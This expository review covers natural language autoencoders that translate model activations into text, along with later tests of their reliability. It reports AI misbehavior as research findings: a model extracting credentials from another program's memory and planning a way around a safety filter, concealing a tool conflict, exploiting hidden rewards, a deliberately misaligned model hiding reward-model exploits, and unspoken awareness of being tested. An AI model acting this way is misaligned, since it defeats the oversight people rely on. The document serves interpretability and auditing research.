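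Anthropic published a similar design, natural language autoencoders, in May 2026. The company built them for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and had already used them to audit new models.

### How the training works

The policy, here called the verbalizer, and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model, whose activations they explain. The verbalizer reads a fixed prompt in which an activation replaces one token. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation, and adds a learned matrix and offset that convert its final state into a rebuilt activation.

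1. The target model reads some text, and the researchers record activations from one layer, scaling each activation h to length 1.
2. The verbalizer writes a group of explanations for each activation.
3. The reconstructor turns each explanation into a rebuilt activation, ĥ.
4. The reconstructor takes one step of ordinary gradient descent toward a smaller error.
5. The verbalizer takes one step of reinforcement learning that favors the explanations with the smallest errors. The published versions for open models use GRPO.

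Both models thus work to lower the same loss,

L = average ‖h − ĥ‖².

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / average ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the round trip gives 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. Chalnev's reconstructions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but that figure is not comparable. Activations of length 1 that share a large common part earn a high cosine similarity even from a constant guess, whereas FVE gives a constant guess nothing.

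The verbalizer and reconstructor trained badly when they started as plain copies of the target model. The verbalizer had never received a deep layer's activation as input, so it wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore began with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed the four or five features that would most help a language model predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. The warm start alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

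Claude wrote the summaries from the text, without access to the activations, so they are informed guesses about what a model would represent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the prompt deliberately "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The summaries' style of short paragraphs with topic headings persisted through all later training.

Reinforcement learning then raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. The FVE rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further gain of the same size took more steps. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. The released verbalizer for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B reaches 0.752 on its training data, as kitft reports in *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*.

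Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the error in the verbalizer's reward with its negative logarithm and added a KL penalty toward the warm-started verbalizer. The penalty kept the explanations fluent. The relabeling argument applies in full because the reconstructor trains alongside the verbalizer, so only the warm start and the penalty keep the explanations close to ordinary English.

The explanations became more informative with training. The researchers tested them on five prediction tasks in which they knew what an activation should contain, and scores improved for all three Claude models. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83 to 86 percent for the Opus 4.6 explanations on a classification task. The tasks are useful for comparing stages of training, but they don't show that the explanations are necessary, because a language model that read the original text would probably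 do well on all five.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also fine-tuned verbalizers from several stages of training to answer questions about activations. All did better than a model without that earlier training, but the warm-started version sometimes beat versions that had received more reinforcement learning. A simpler method, first training a model to reproduce the words that came before an activation, often worked about as well and took less compute.

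### Garbled text, copying and hidden codes

The researchers considered two kinds of degenerate output. The verbalizer could write unreadable strings that only the reconstructor could decode. Or it could copy the text the target model had read, which would work because a reconstructor built from the same model would enter much the same internal state on reading it.

In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE rose. The team introduced the warm start because of these runs.

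Explanations sometimes copy sentences from the context word for word. An explanation has fewer than 500 tokens, which is too few to hold a whole training context but plenty for the last few sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that describing the model's own processing may be a better use of this limited space than quoting, but warn that more training pressure could bring copying back.

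A subtler possibility was that the explanations hid a code in readable text, like the one researchers found in CycleGAN's maps in 2017. The team tested for this by altering finished explanations and measuring how much the reconstructor's FVE fell. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French each lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. This is evidence against a code based on synonyms or word order, but rewording would not remove any false statements that help the reconstructor.

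Two other alterations hurt reconstruction much more. One condensed the explanation to two or three sentences, and the other made it coherent, partly by removing claims that contradicted each other. This effect may also have grown late in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't count it as evidence of a code, since both alterations remove information. That is reasonable, but it also means that incoherent material was helping reconstruction. An explanation with two incompatible guesses about the text may allow a more accurate reconstruction than one with a single guess, much as *Cmprsr*'s compressor learned to list many possible answers, but a reader can't tell from it which guess is right.

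Writing quality fell steadily throughout training, which did not surprise the team, since nothing in the reward favors good writing. The form of the reward also seems to affect writing quality. In informal experiments without the logarithm in the reward, training was slower and some task scores were slightly lower, but writing quality and coherence were substantially higher at the same reconstruction quality (FVE).

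Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough optimization pressure would probably produce a private code eventually, but they had not seen one in any run that began with the warm start.

### Why false details persist

The verbalizers made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat as the FVE rose. One explanation, for a passage about Korean historical records, stated that the text referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the passage never mentions. Another, for the opening of a rhyme about a carrot, quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which is not in the input.

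To study these confabulations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out checkable claims and judge them against the text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Most false claims were still related to the text. True claims were more likely to recur in the explanations of neighboring tokens, so the team trusts a recurring theme more than a detail that appears once.

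They then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much reconstruction worsened. Deleting a true claim hurt more on average than deleting a false one, which suggests that the reward favors truth to some extent. But among false claims, deleting one related to the text hurt more than deleting an unrelated one, so the reconstructor apparently used information in the related falsehoods. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers consider reconstruction only a weak test of any single claim.

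Simple arithmetic shows how guessing can pay. Suppose a text names one of four kings, all equally likely, and each king contributes a component of length 1 to the activation, at right angles to the other three. If the explanation mentions only "a king", the reconstructor does best to output the average of the four components, which leaves a squared error of 0.75. Now suppose the verbalizer always names a king and is right 40 percent of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other three. A reconstructor that has learned these odds mixes the components in the proportions 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the average error is

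1 − (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²) = 0.72.

The reward goes up although 60 percent of the names are false. Even a name picked at random would not lower the reward, because the reconstructor would learn to ignore it. A frozen reconstructor that treated every name as true would have an average error of 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, and training against it would lead the verbalizer to write "a king" instead. Training the two models together helps the reconstructor adapt to the verbalizer, but it may also remove the penalty for making things up.

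The warm start may contribute too. Claude could see the text when it wrote the warm-start summaries, and its prompt included a suggestion to give examples from that text. A verbalizer that learns to imitate these summaries learns to write quotations, but it has to guess the words from a single activation.

Readers can easily catch false claims about the text by checking the text, but they can't check claims about what the model is planning or suspects this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer, because it is a full language model, can draw conclusions that were never in the activation. They use its explanations to form hypotheses, which they test by other means.

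### Findings that other methods confirmed

The clearest success involves early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. One message, from someone drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, got a reply in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the point in the message where the word "vodka" appeared. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, which calls the verbalizer an activation oracle, reports that a sparse autoencoder feature for Russia became active at the word "next", where the explanations also brought up Russian.

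The pattern held in five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. The explanations kept mentioning the language of the eventual reply and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. When the team replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. This persistence led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language. The explanations had led the team to a specific prediction about something outside the model, and a search for such data confirmed it.

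In another case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 told the user that the answer was 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The verbalizer's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance, and that ideas of deception appeared only once it was giving the answer. An attribution graph, which estimates how features cause an output, supported the first part by showing that the model drew on an answer it had computed before calling the tool. The earlier system card credits the graph with this discovery and uses the verbalizer mainly to support the second part, so the case is more an example of the two methods agreeing than of the verbalizer discovering something.

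The reconstructor also makes it possible to test an explanation by editing it. Given a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 usually ends the second line with "rabbit", and the explanation at the end of the first line already mentions rabbits. The team changed every "rabbit" in the explanation to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two results, and added it to the model's real activation:

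h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. At a high enough strength "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. It did work on Haiku 3.5, with a verbalizer trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

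A second experiment avoids the objection that adding a mouse direction might simply make a model more inclined to write "mouse". The prompt asked for an odd number but contained a line of code that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random direction of the same kind. The edit contained no numbers, so the effect must have come from the meaning of the words. The setup is fragile, though, because small changes to the prompt alter the model's behavior, and the team could not reproduce that behavior through Anthropic's public interface.

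Both experiments are also evidence against a private code between the verbalizer and reconstructor, at least for the words involved. If "rabbit" or "reward" had come to encode something else, editing those words according to their ordinary meanings would not have steered the model in the expected direction. The experiments are weaker evidence about whether the verbalizer reports everything important, since the steering depends mainly on the reconstructor.

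Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model, compares explanations with sparse autoencoder features. In one session, the model lacked the credentials to sign a code change and tried to extract them from another program's memory. Features for security risks became active, and the explanations described an attempt to extract secrets. In a second session, a safety filter blocked a dangerous setting and the model planned a way around it. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations became active, but the explanations described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic considers the features and explanations compatible because, in its view, the model represented that it was bypassing a check but not that this was wrong. This interpretation may be correct, but no third method confirmed it.

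### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well because it recognizes a test. Researchers can count how often a model says in its reasoning that it suspects a test, but not the times it suspects one without saying so. In one test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It declined to blackmail him, and the transcript never mentioned a test, but an explanation of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

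To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts, generated an explanation for each token, and had a language model judge whether the explanation referred to a test. They flagged a transcript if the language model found at least one such explanation. Its judgments matched those of two of the researchers on 97 percent of 186 explanations.

The method flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. According to Anthropic, the method flagged 16 percent of transcripts on a test of destructive actions during coding and 26 percent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations on Anthropic's website. It flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions, and both were discussions about designing evaluations.

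The rates depend on the counting rule. If one explanation in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, checking 50 explanations per transcript would wrongly flag about 5 percent of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The low rate for ordinary conversations suggests that such mistakes are rarer than that, at least for ordinary text. But benchmark questions have a recognizable format, so the verbalizer might identify the benchmark even where the target model had not.

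No one can observe the model's suspicion directly, so the team checked whether the measured rate changed when it should. They derived a direction in the model's activations by comparing a prompt that announced a test with a similar prompt that did not. On all six evaluations they tried, adding this direction to the activations raised the rate and subtracting it lowered the rate. They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to resemble real requests, for instance by turning a chemistry question into a message from someone in a laboratory. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several differences were within the noise.

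These checks support using the rate to compare evaluations, which is all the researchers claim. On the blackmail test, the explanations showed awareness less often than the model's own words did. The verbalizer produced explanations that didn't mention suspicion even for tokens right next to an open statement of it, so the lack of a mention is weak evidence that a model suspects nothing.

### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

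The last test has a known answer. Anthropic had earlier trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about an Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. For example, reward models were said to give higher scores to recipes that included chocolate and lower scores to answers that recommended seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. An auditor wins by discovering the common cause of the resulting behaviors, which is that the model has learned about these biases and acts on them.

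The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could talk to the model and use tools. Anthropic reports that the agent won 12 to 15 percent of the time with a natural language autoencoder and no access to the model's training data, and less than 3 percent of the time with other interpretability tools instead. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found explanations that connected this to known biases of reward models. Some explanations named the Oxford study.

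Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on general text, without the invented documents, but they started it from a copy of the misaligned model, whose weights already contained knowledge of the study. An explanation that mentions the study might therefore come from the verbalizer's own weights and not from the activation. The difference may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, but it matters to someone asking what the model was computing at that moment.

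The benefit also depended on which training data the agents could search. The autoencoder raised the success rate of agents that could search all of it. It did not help agents that could search only the general text from the first stage of training, because searching that text for "reward model" turned up the invented documents almost immediately. The autoencoder also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviors the agents discovered.

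The choice of layer also mattered. The researchers trained this autoencoder just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from autoencoders trained two thirds of the way through, the position used for the other Claude models, mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to read. Trying every layer would take a lot of compute, since each explanation is about 500 tokens long and explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript at just one layer means generating about 5 million tokens.

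## Outside tests of activation explanations, 2026

Anthropic released training code and several trained verbalizers and reconstructors for open models, so other researchers could test natural language autoencoders and retrain them with changes. Most of these tests examine how reliably a good reconstruction score indicates that an explanation is true.

### Starting from false statements

One team changed the summaries that Claude writes for the warm start. It trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code but only a fifth of the documents. With ordinary summaries, the final FVE was 0.70, compared with 0.75 for Anthropic's version.

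In the first experiment, the team added a sentence to every summary: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its explanations with this sentence. Within the first 100 of 780 reinforcement learning steps, the sentence had disappeared from every explanation. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that never changes gives the reconstructor no information about a particular activation, so the verbalizer got a higher reward by using those tokens for something else.

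The team then had Claude add a love of Carthage to the summaries, with phrases such as "like Carthage's legendary merchant networks". After 100 training steps, 9 percent of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6 percent did. Training thus removed biases that didn't help reconstruction.

False statements that vary with the text were much harder to remove. In the third experiment, the team told Claude to write something false but related to each text. Given an advertisement for a workshop on *arpilleras*, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that *arpilleras* came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. It still quoted the last word of the text correctly, as it almost always did.

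The team generated explanations for 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 then split each explanation into claims and scored each claim against the text. The team calls a claim that fits the text "plausible" rather than "true", because a claim can fit the text without describing the model's computation.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
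|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The system that started from false summaries reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible. In the normal system, reinforcement learning raised the FVE but made the claims less accurate. After a warm start on false summaries, the KL penalty in Anthropic's recipe would have favored false statements.

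The team offers two possible reasons for the high score. One is that a few true words account for most of it. An explanation usually ends with a paragraph about the last token of the text. Earlier work found that deleting this paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other two barely matters. The team warm-started an autoencoder on last paragraphs alone, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide similar evidence from another small model, Qwen3-8B. They trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens of each text, with no explanation, and it reached 0.64.

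The other explanation is that the false statements depend on the text in a way the reconstructor can learn. A false claim about Portuguese fishing villages and craft traditions still suggests a text about traditional crafts. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment does not show how much each contributes.

The result may not hold for larger models. In explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations, 64 percent of claims about the theme, 28 percent of claims about names and 24 percent of claims about details were true. A different model judged those claims, so the comparison is rough. Still, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder had an FVE of only 0.61, so a system with a higher FVE does not necessarily produce more accurate explanations.

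### Which words carry the score

Another researcher trained an autoencoder for a larger model, Qwen 3.6-27B. Reinforcement learning raised its FVE from 0.185 to 0.413, but a language model's check found no support in the text for about 90 percent of the names, numbers and quotations in the explanations. Ten language models compared explanations from before and after this training and chose the later ones only 54.5 percent of the time.

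To find out which words the reconstructor used, the researcher rewrote 400 explanations in two ways and ran them through the same reconstructor, now frozen. Swapping names, numbers and quotations for others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average. Changing topics and style while keeping those details lowered it by only 0.072. In one case, replacing "Bing Maps" with "Stripe Payment" and "Redmond, WA" with "Austin" lowered the FVE by 0.89, while changing "technical geospatial context" to "financial accounting scenario" and making similar edits lowered it by 0.003. Anthropic's public models showed the same pattern, with average drops of 0.394 and 0.103.

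The reconstructor therefore depended heavily on details that were mostly false. Wrong names can still be informative, as in the example of the four kings. But the new name in a swap also misdirects the reconstructor, so the loss overstates how much information the old name carried.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in explanations from the public Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer. Only about 2 percent of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction, though that figure is a lower bound because the test often misses claims that matter. Paraphrasing whole explanations did little harm, while masking their content words ruined the reconstruction. Dingeto concludes that the score depends on the general gist of an explanation.

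The two results can both be right. The word-swap test changes every name and number at once, while Dingeto changes a single claim and leaves the rest of the explanation to indicate the topic. Names also convey the topic, since "Bing Maps" suggests maps and software as well as a particular product. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports measurements that support this reading. Changing one token rotated the reconstructed activation by an average of 1.6 degrees, while the reconstruction differed from the real activation by about 22 degrees. The paper estimates that it would take about 62 changed tokens to move the reconstruction by 22 degrees.

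### Adding a reward for facts

The researcher who ran the word-swap test then added a fact check to the reward:

g = (names and numbers in the explanation that also appear in the text) / (all names and numbers in the explanation)

new reward = reconstruction reward + λ · g,

where λ is the weight of the fact check. If an explanation mentions "Jake" and "17" but only "Jake" appears in the text, g is 0.5.

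| Steps with the fact check | Average g | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.124 | 0.413 |
| 400 | 0.268 | 0.417 |
| 800 | 0.417 | 0.419 |

The verbalizer's share of correct names and numbers more than tripled, and reconstruction did not get worse. The reconstructor apparently worked about as well with true details as with false ones, but the reconstruction reward alone had not trained the verbalizer to produce true ones. The ten language models chose the new explanations 83.6 percent of the time.

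The evidence comes from one model and one forum post. Even at the end of training, more than half of the names and numbers in the explanations were not in the text. The fact check looks only for exact matches, so it would reject "seventeen" if the text had "17", and accept "Jake sued Mary" if the text had "Mary sued Jake". A verbalizer could raise g by copying names from the text or by mentioning only those it had high confidence in. The post does not report a run of the same length without the fact check, so the FVE might have risen further without it.

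Bazzani and Mossing used a judge that can assess whole statements. Claude Opus 4.8 reads the text along with four continuations written by the target model, and gives each explanation a score s from 1 to 9 for accuracy. The training adds

0.0213 × (s − 5)/4

to the reconstruction reward, which makes accuracy responsible for about half of the variation in the total.

When Bazzani and Mossing used this reward throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. One text announced a Korean-language event whose winner would get Cornell gift cards. The ordinary verbalizer placed the event at UC Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, while the one trained with the judge described an academic event in a "likely university setting". The judge was instructed to give almost no credit for vague statements but to penalize false ones heavily, so being vague was still safer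 than guessing.

Using the judge only for a final 50 steps, after 500 without it, worked better. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and the explanations only slightly vaguer. Most other test scores stayed about as high, but the verbalizer less often mentioned concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. Opus was told to ignore claims about the model's inner state because it could not check them, so this training gave no direct incentive to make those claims accurate.

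### Text inversion

An explanation can be correct without revealing anything about a model's thinking. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes text inversion, in which a model recovers the words near an activation and answers by paraphrasing them. A system that has recovered the prompt can make a good guess about what a model is planning, just as a person reading the prompt could. Chalnev suspected something similar in the first version of the round trip. *Cycle consistent activation oracles* calls its outputs very lossy and says they are usually guesses about the surrounding context.

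A test on about 900 mathematics problems shows how well such guessing can score. The target models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, had to answer at once without writing out any reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote imitation explanations from the problem statements, without access to the activations. A single imitation usually gave a worse reconstruction than the real explanation, but the best of ten could match it. Picking the best of ten does use the activation, since the reconstruction score depends on it, but the choice adds at most log₂10, or about 3.3 bits, of information about the activation.

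The reconstructions were also too coarse to show fine details of a calculation. One problem asked how many 24-cent cans of soup a person could buy for a dollar. The researchers varied the price and averaged the activations across the versions. Using that average as a constant guess for every version came closer to the real activations than any of the three autoencoders' reconstructions did. For Qwen2.5-7B, a constant guess was also closer than the reconstructions across different problems.

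The explanations still contained hints of the models' calculations. Among the 123 easiest problems, 84 percent of Gemma's explanations for correctly solved problems mentioned the answer, but only 42 percent singled it out from other numbers, and 16 percent resembled a chain of reasoning. When Gemma was wrong, its explanation never singled out the answer it was about to give, and only one of 78 resembled a chain of reasoning. Guessing would produce this pattern, because a path to a correct answer is easier to invent than a path to a wrong one. However, some models may do little reasoning before they answer, which would leave little to report.

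Other experiments rule out text inversion by keeping the text the same. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of each of four open models to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word was "moon", "ship" or "snow", depending on the version. All three versions received the same prompts, which contained none of these words. At positions where the text was identical across versions, the explanations named their own model's secret word 12 to 25 percent of the time and another version's word at most 2.8 percent of the time.

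The verbalizers had trained on the original models and could not have learned which version hid which word, so this difference could only have come from the activations. This avoids the problem with Anthropic's audit, where the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used a related method, subtracting the original model's activations from the altered model's and having a verbalizer describe the difference. This recovered the hidden word for most of the models. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) includes a test for systems that answer questions about activations. The test gives a system activations from the same tokens preceded by different contexts and checks whether its answers differ in meaningful ways.

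Bazzani and Mossing also found that explanations of a model's activations can contain information that the model could not report from the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blog author's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. Under almost all of 32 wordings of the questions, it was more accurate when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the texts. But the verbalizer that wrote the explanations is also a language model, and may have drawn some of these conclusions itself. Controlled experiments with other methods have found that descriptions of activations often reflect the knowledge of the model that writes them. An auditor may also find it simpler to use a stronger model, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the texts alone.

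### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests the wrong property. They imagine an explanation which says that an activation "fires on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to identify the activation. The second part is a claim about what the activation does. If that claim adds nothing to the reconstruction, deleting it leaves the score unchanged. If it changes the reconstruction, the score depends on where its words move the rebuilt activation, so a false claim that moves it to the same place would earn the same reward.

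Intervening on a model's features can test whether they help produce its answer, and a reconstruction score provides no comparable test. When Claude Haiku 3.5 names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature for Texas becomes active before the model answers "Austin". Researchers replaced that feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The replacement should not have had this effect if the Texas feature had played no part in producing the original answer.

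Šekrst and Geld apply the same reasoning to the experiment in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from explanations. They argue that the score measures closeness to the text, which would explain why deleting true claims, usually the closest, affected the score most and deleting unrelated false claims affected it least. They also point out that a reward favoring truth should have made false claims rarer during training, but their rate stayed flat. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiment did not test claims about the model's thinking.

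*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tests separately whether reconstruction can identify an activation and whether it can distinguish true descriptions of that activation from false ones. It uses the public Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder and 40 conversations. The reconstructor turns each candidate explanation into an activation, and the explanation that lands closest to the real activation wins. The verbalizer's own explanation beat explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But against a copy with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", it won only 60.2 percent of the time. With 35 conversations, the 95 percent interval runs from 47 to 73 percent, so this result could be chance.

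Falsifying the claims increased the reconstruction error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while light paraphrases that kept the meaning increased it by 1.78 degrees. Paraphrases by another model still did little damage overall, so a private vocabulary is an unlikely cause of the poor result. Shuffling the words did about seven times as much damage as a typical paraphrase, so the reconstructor uses word order.

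The 60.2 percent figure is hard to interpret because the test assumes that the verbalizer's original claims are true, although most specific claims from small models are false. A comparison between two false claims has no right answer. If only 20 percent of the original claims were true, a reconstructor that always picked the true claim when there was one, and guessed otherwise, would also score 60 percent. The tiny changes in angle do not depend on this assumption, so they are better evidence that the reward barely responds to a single false claim.

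The argument applies less well to the developers' strongest results, because those results do not rest on the reconstruction score. The team confirmed the explanations that mentioned Russian by finding the mistranslated training data, and those about rhymes by steering the model. Šekrst and Geld accept the steering as a real test but say that the evidence comes from the intervention. They also suggest that changing "reward" to "penalty" may have worked like adding an instruction to the prompt. In that case, the change would show that the activation affects the choice, but not that the activation is a belief about rewards.

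Steering results also need controls. In the mathematics test, Gemma was asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite, and answered 561 instead of 6. Its explanation mentioned Carmichael numbers, composite numbers of which 561 is the smallest. After the researchers edited out this apparent mistake and steered Gemma with the difference, it answered 6. But across 65 problems, such edits corrected 11 answers, while edits taken from a random other problem corrected 10. Disturbing the activation was often sufficient to change the answer. The developers' experiment with odd and even numbers is stronger evidence because the edited explanation had more effect than a random direction.

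A model's unspoken awareness of being tested is harder to confirm. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond to the developers' steering and rewritten prompts in the same way as awareness of a test. They add that independent checks are hardest to find for suspicions and hidden goals. Anthropic's public announcement was less cautious than the technical paper. It introduced the method as a way to read activations that "encode Claude's thoughts".

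Bazzani and Mossing found mixed evidence on whether better reconstruction makes explanations more useful for audits. Every score they tracked rose sharply in the first 100 training steps. Over the next 400, reconstruction kept improving, but explanations became better at revealing secret words and worse at revealing how a model solved a mathematics problem or when a book was written. Another test measured whether explanations showed if a misleading hint was responsible for Qwen3-8B's wrong answer. Neither longer training nor an improved autoencoder raised that score. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study in which explanations were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behavior. Šekrst and Geld say reconstruction does not check causal claims of this kind.

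### Scoring with an independent reconstructor

Dingeto looked for private codes in small models that processed made-up stories and marketplace scenes. The texts were filled-in templates, so the correct details, such as names or objects, were always known. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed codes in which the reconstructor relied on false words.

Dingeto detected these codes with an independent reconstructor, which was trained on the same kind of activations but never saw the explanations from the original verbalizer and reconstructor. For the details where a code had formed, the original reconstructor relied on the verbalizer's wording in 53 to 89 percent of cases, and the independent one in only 8 to 23 percent. Both used the true claims. If the independent reconstructor had just been worse, it should have used the true claims less too.

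This test would also catch the weekday swap, since a separately trained reconstructor would turn "Wednesday" into *mercredi*. It would not catch every false statement, because an explanation that names Bing Maps when the text is about another map service could still help any reconstructor that knows what Bing Maps is.

Finding codes in these small models doesn't prove that Anthropic's autoencoders have them. Paraphrasing did little damage in both Anthropic's experiments and Dingeto's test of the public Qwen verbalizer. Dingeto attributes that verbalizer's poor details mainly to information missing from the activations, because simple probes could recover few specific facts from them.

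### Training the target model

In July 2026, Dingeto proposed changing the target model so that chosen facts stay readable in its activations. The method, called RECAP, adds small linear predictors during the target model's training. The model minimizes

language-modeling loss + w · prediction loss,

where the second term measures how badly the predictors recover the chosen facts from an activation, and w sets its weight. The correct answers come from the text, so the predictors do not depend on a verbalizer's wording. After training, Dingeto discards the predictors and tests the activations with newly trained probes, in case the model and the original predictors have adapted to each other.

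In the small models, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared, although the language-modeling loss rose by 0.001 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

The gains were smaller on Pythia-160M, a language model trained on real text. Dingeto chose 64 words whose presence in the recent text should remain readable. A new verbalizer's statements about these words were true 44 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for an ordinary version of the model, but the verbalizer mentioned only 29 percent of the words that were present. A probe that read the activation directly did better. Given one true and one false statement from the verbalizer, it scored the true one higher about 96 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent without RECAP.

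Dingeto also simulated an attacker who replaces a true word in an explanation with a false one, chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. The best replacements removed about 87 percent of the penalty for using a false word. The probe still ranked true words above these false ones 95 percent of the time with RECAP, but only 51 percent without it. The attacker could edit only the explanation, not the activation that the probe read.

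RECAP protects only the chosen content. For other words, the probe did no better with RECAP than without it. The readable information also fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the predictors stay in use. Altering the stored information barely changed the model's behavior, so a fact can be readable while having little effect on what the model does. RECAP also needs correct labels for whatever should stay readable. A program can check which words a passage contains, but nobody has such labels for a model's plans or suspicions.

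## Attempts to do without human judges, 2021 to 2026

A round trip could replace people in two jobs. One is labeling, which means supplying the reference translations, captions or answers that a model would otherwise learn from. The other is oversight, which means checking whether a model is honest and does what people want. Success at labeling is weak evidence that a round trip would work for oversight. Researchers could tell that dual learning improved translation because they had human translations to compare with, but oversight matters most where nobody has the right answer.

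### A reward for useful answers

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the AI safety research group Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes such a case. An AI guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor forecasts what a camera will show if the AI follows a given plan, and the AI follows plans whose forecasts look good to people. Some plans keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it while the camera shows a fake picture of it. The forecasts for both kinds of plan look the same, but the predictor could hardly forecast the fake picture without representing the tampering somewhere in its activations. The problem is to train another network, the reporter, to use those activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

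People can label only the situations they understand, and two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on these. A "direct translator" reports what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that instead. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and then the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Friedl et al. (2026) have since stated the problem formally with causal diagrams.

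ARC then offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, one family of proposals rewarded the reporter for being useful to another AI. The most common version closely resembles the natural language autoencoders of 2026:

1. The reporter answers questions about the predictor's state.
2. A second model uses the answers to guess the predictor's activations.
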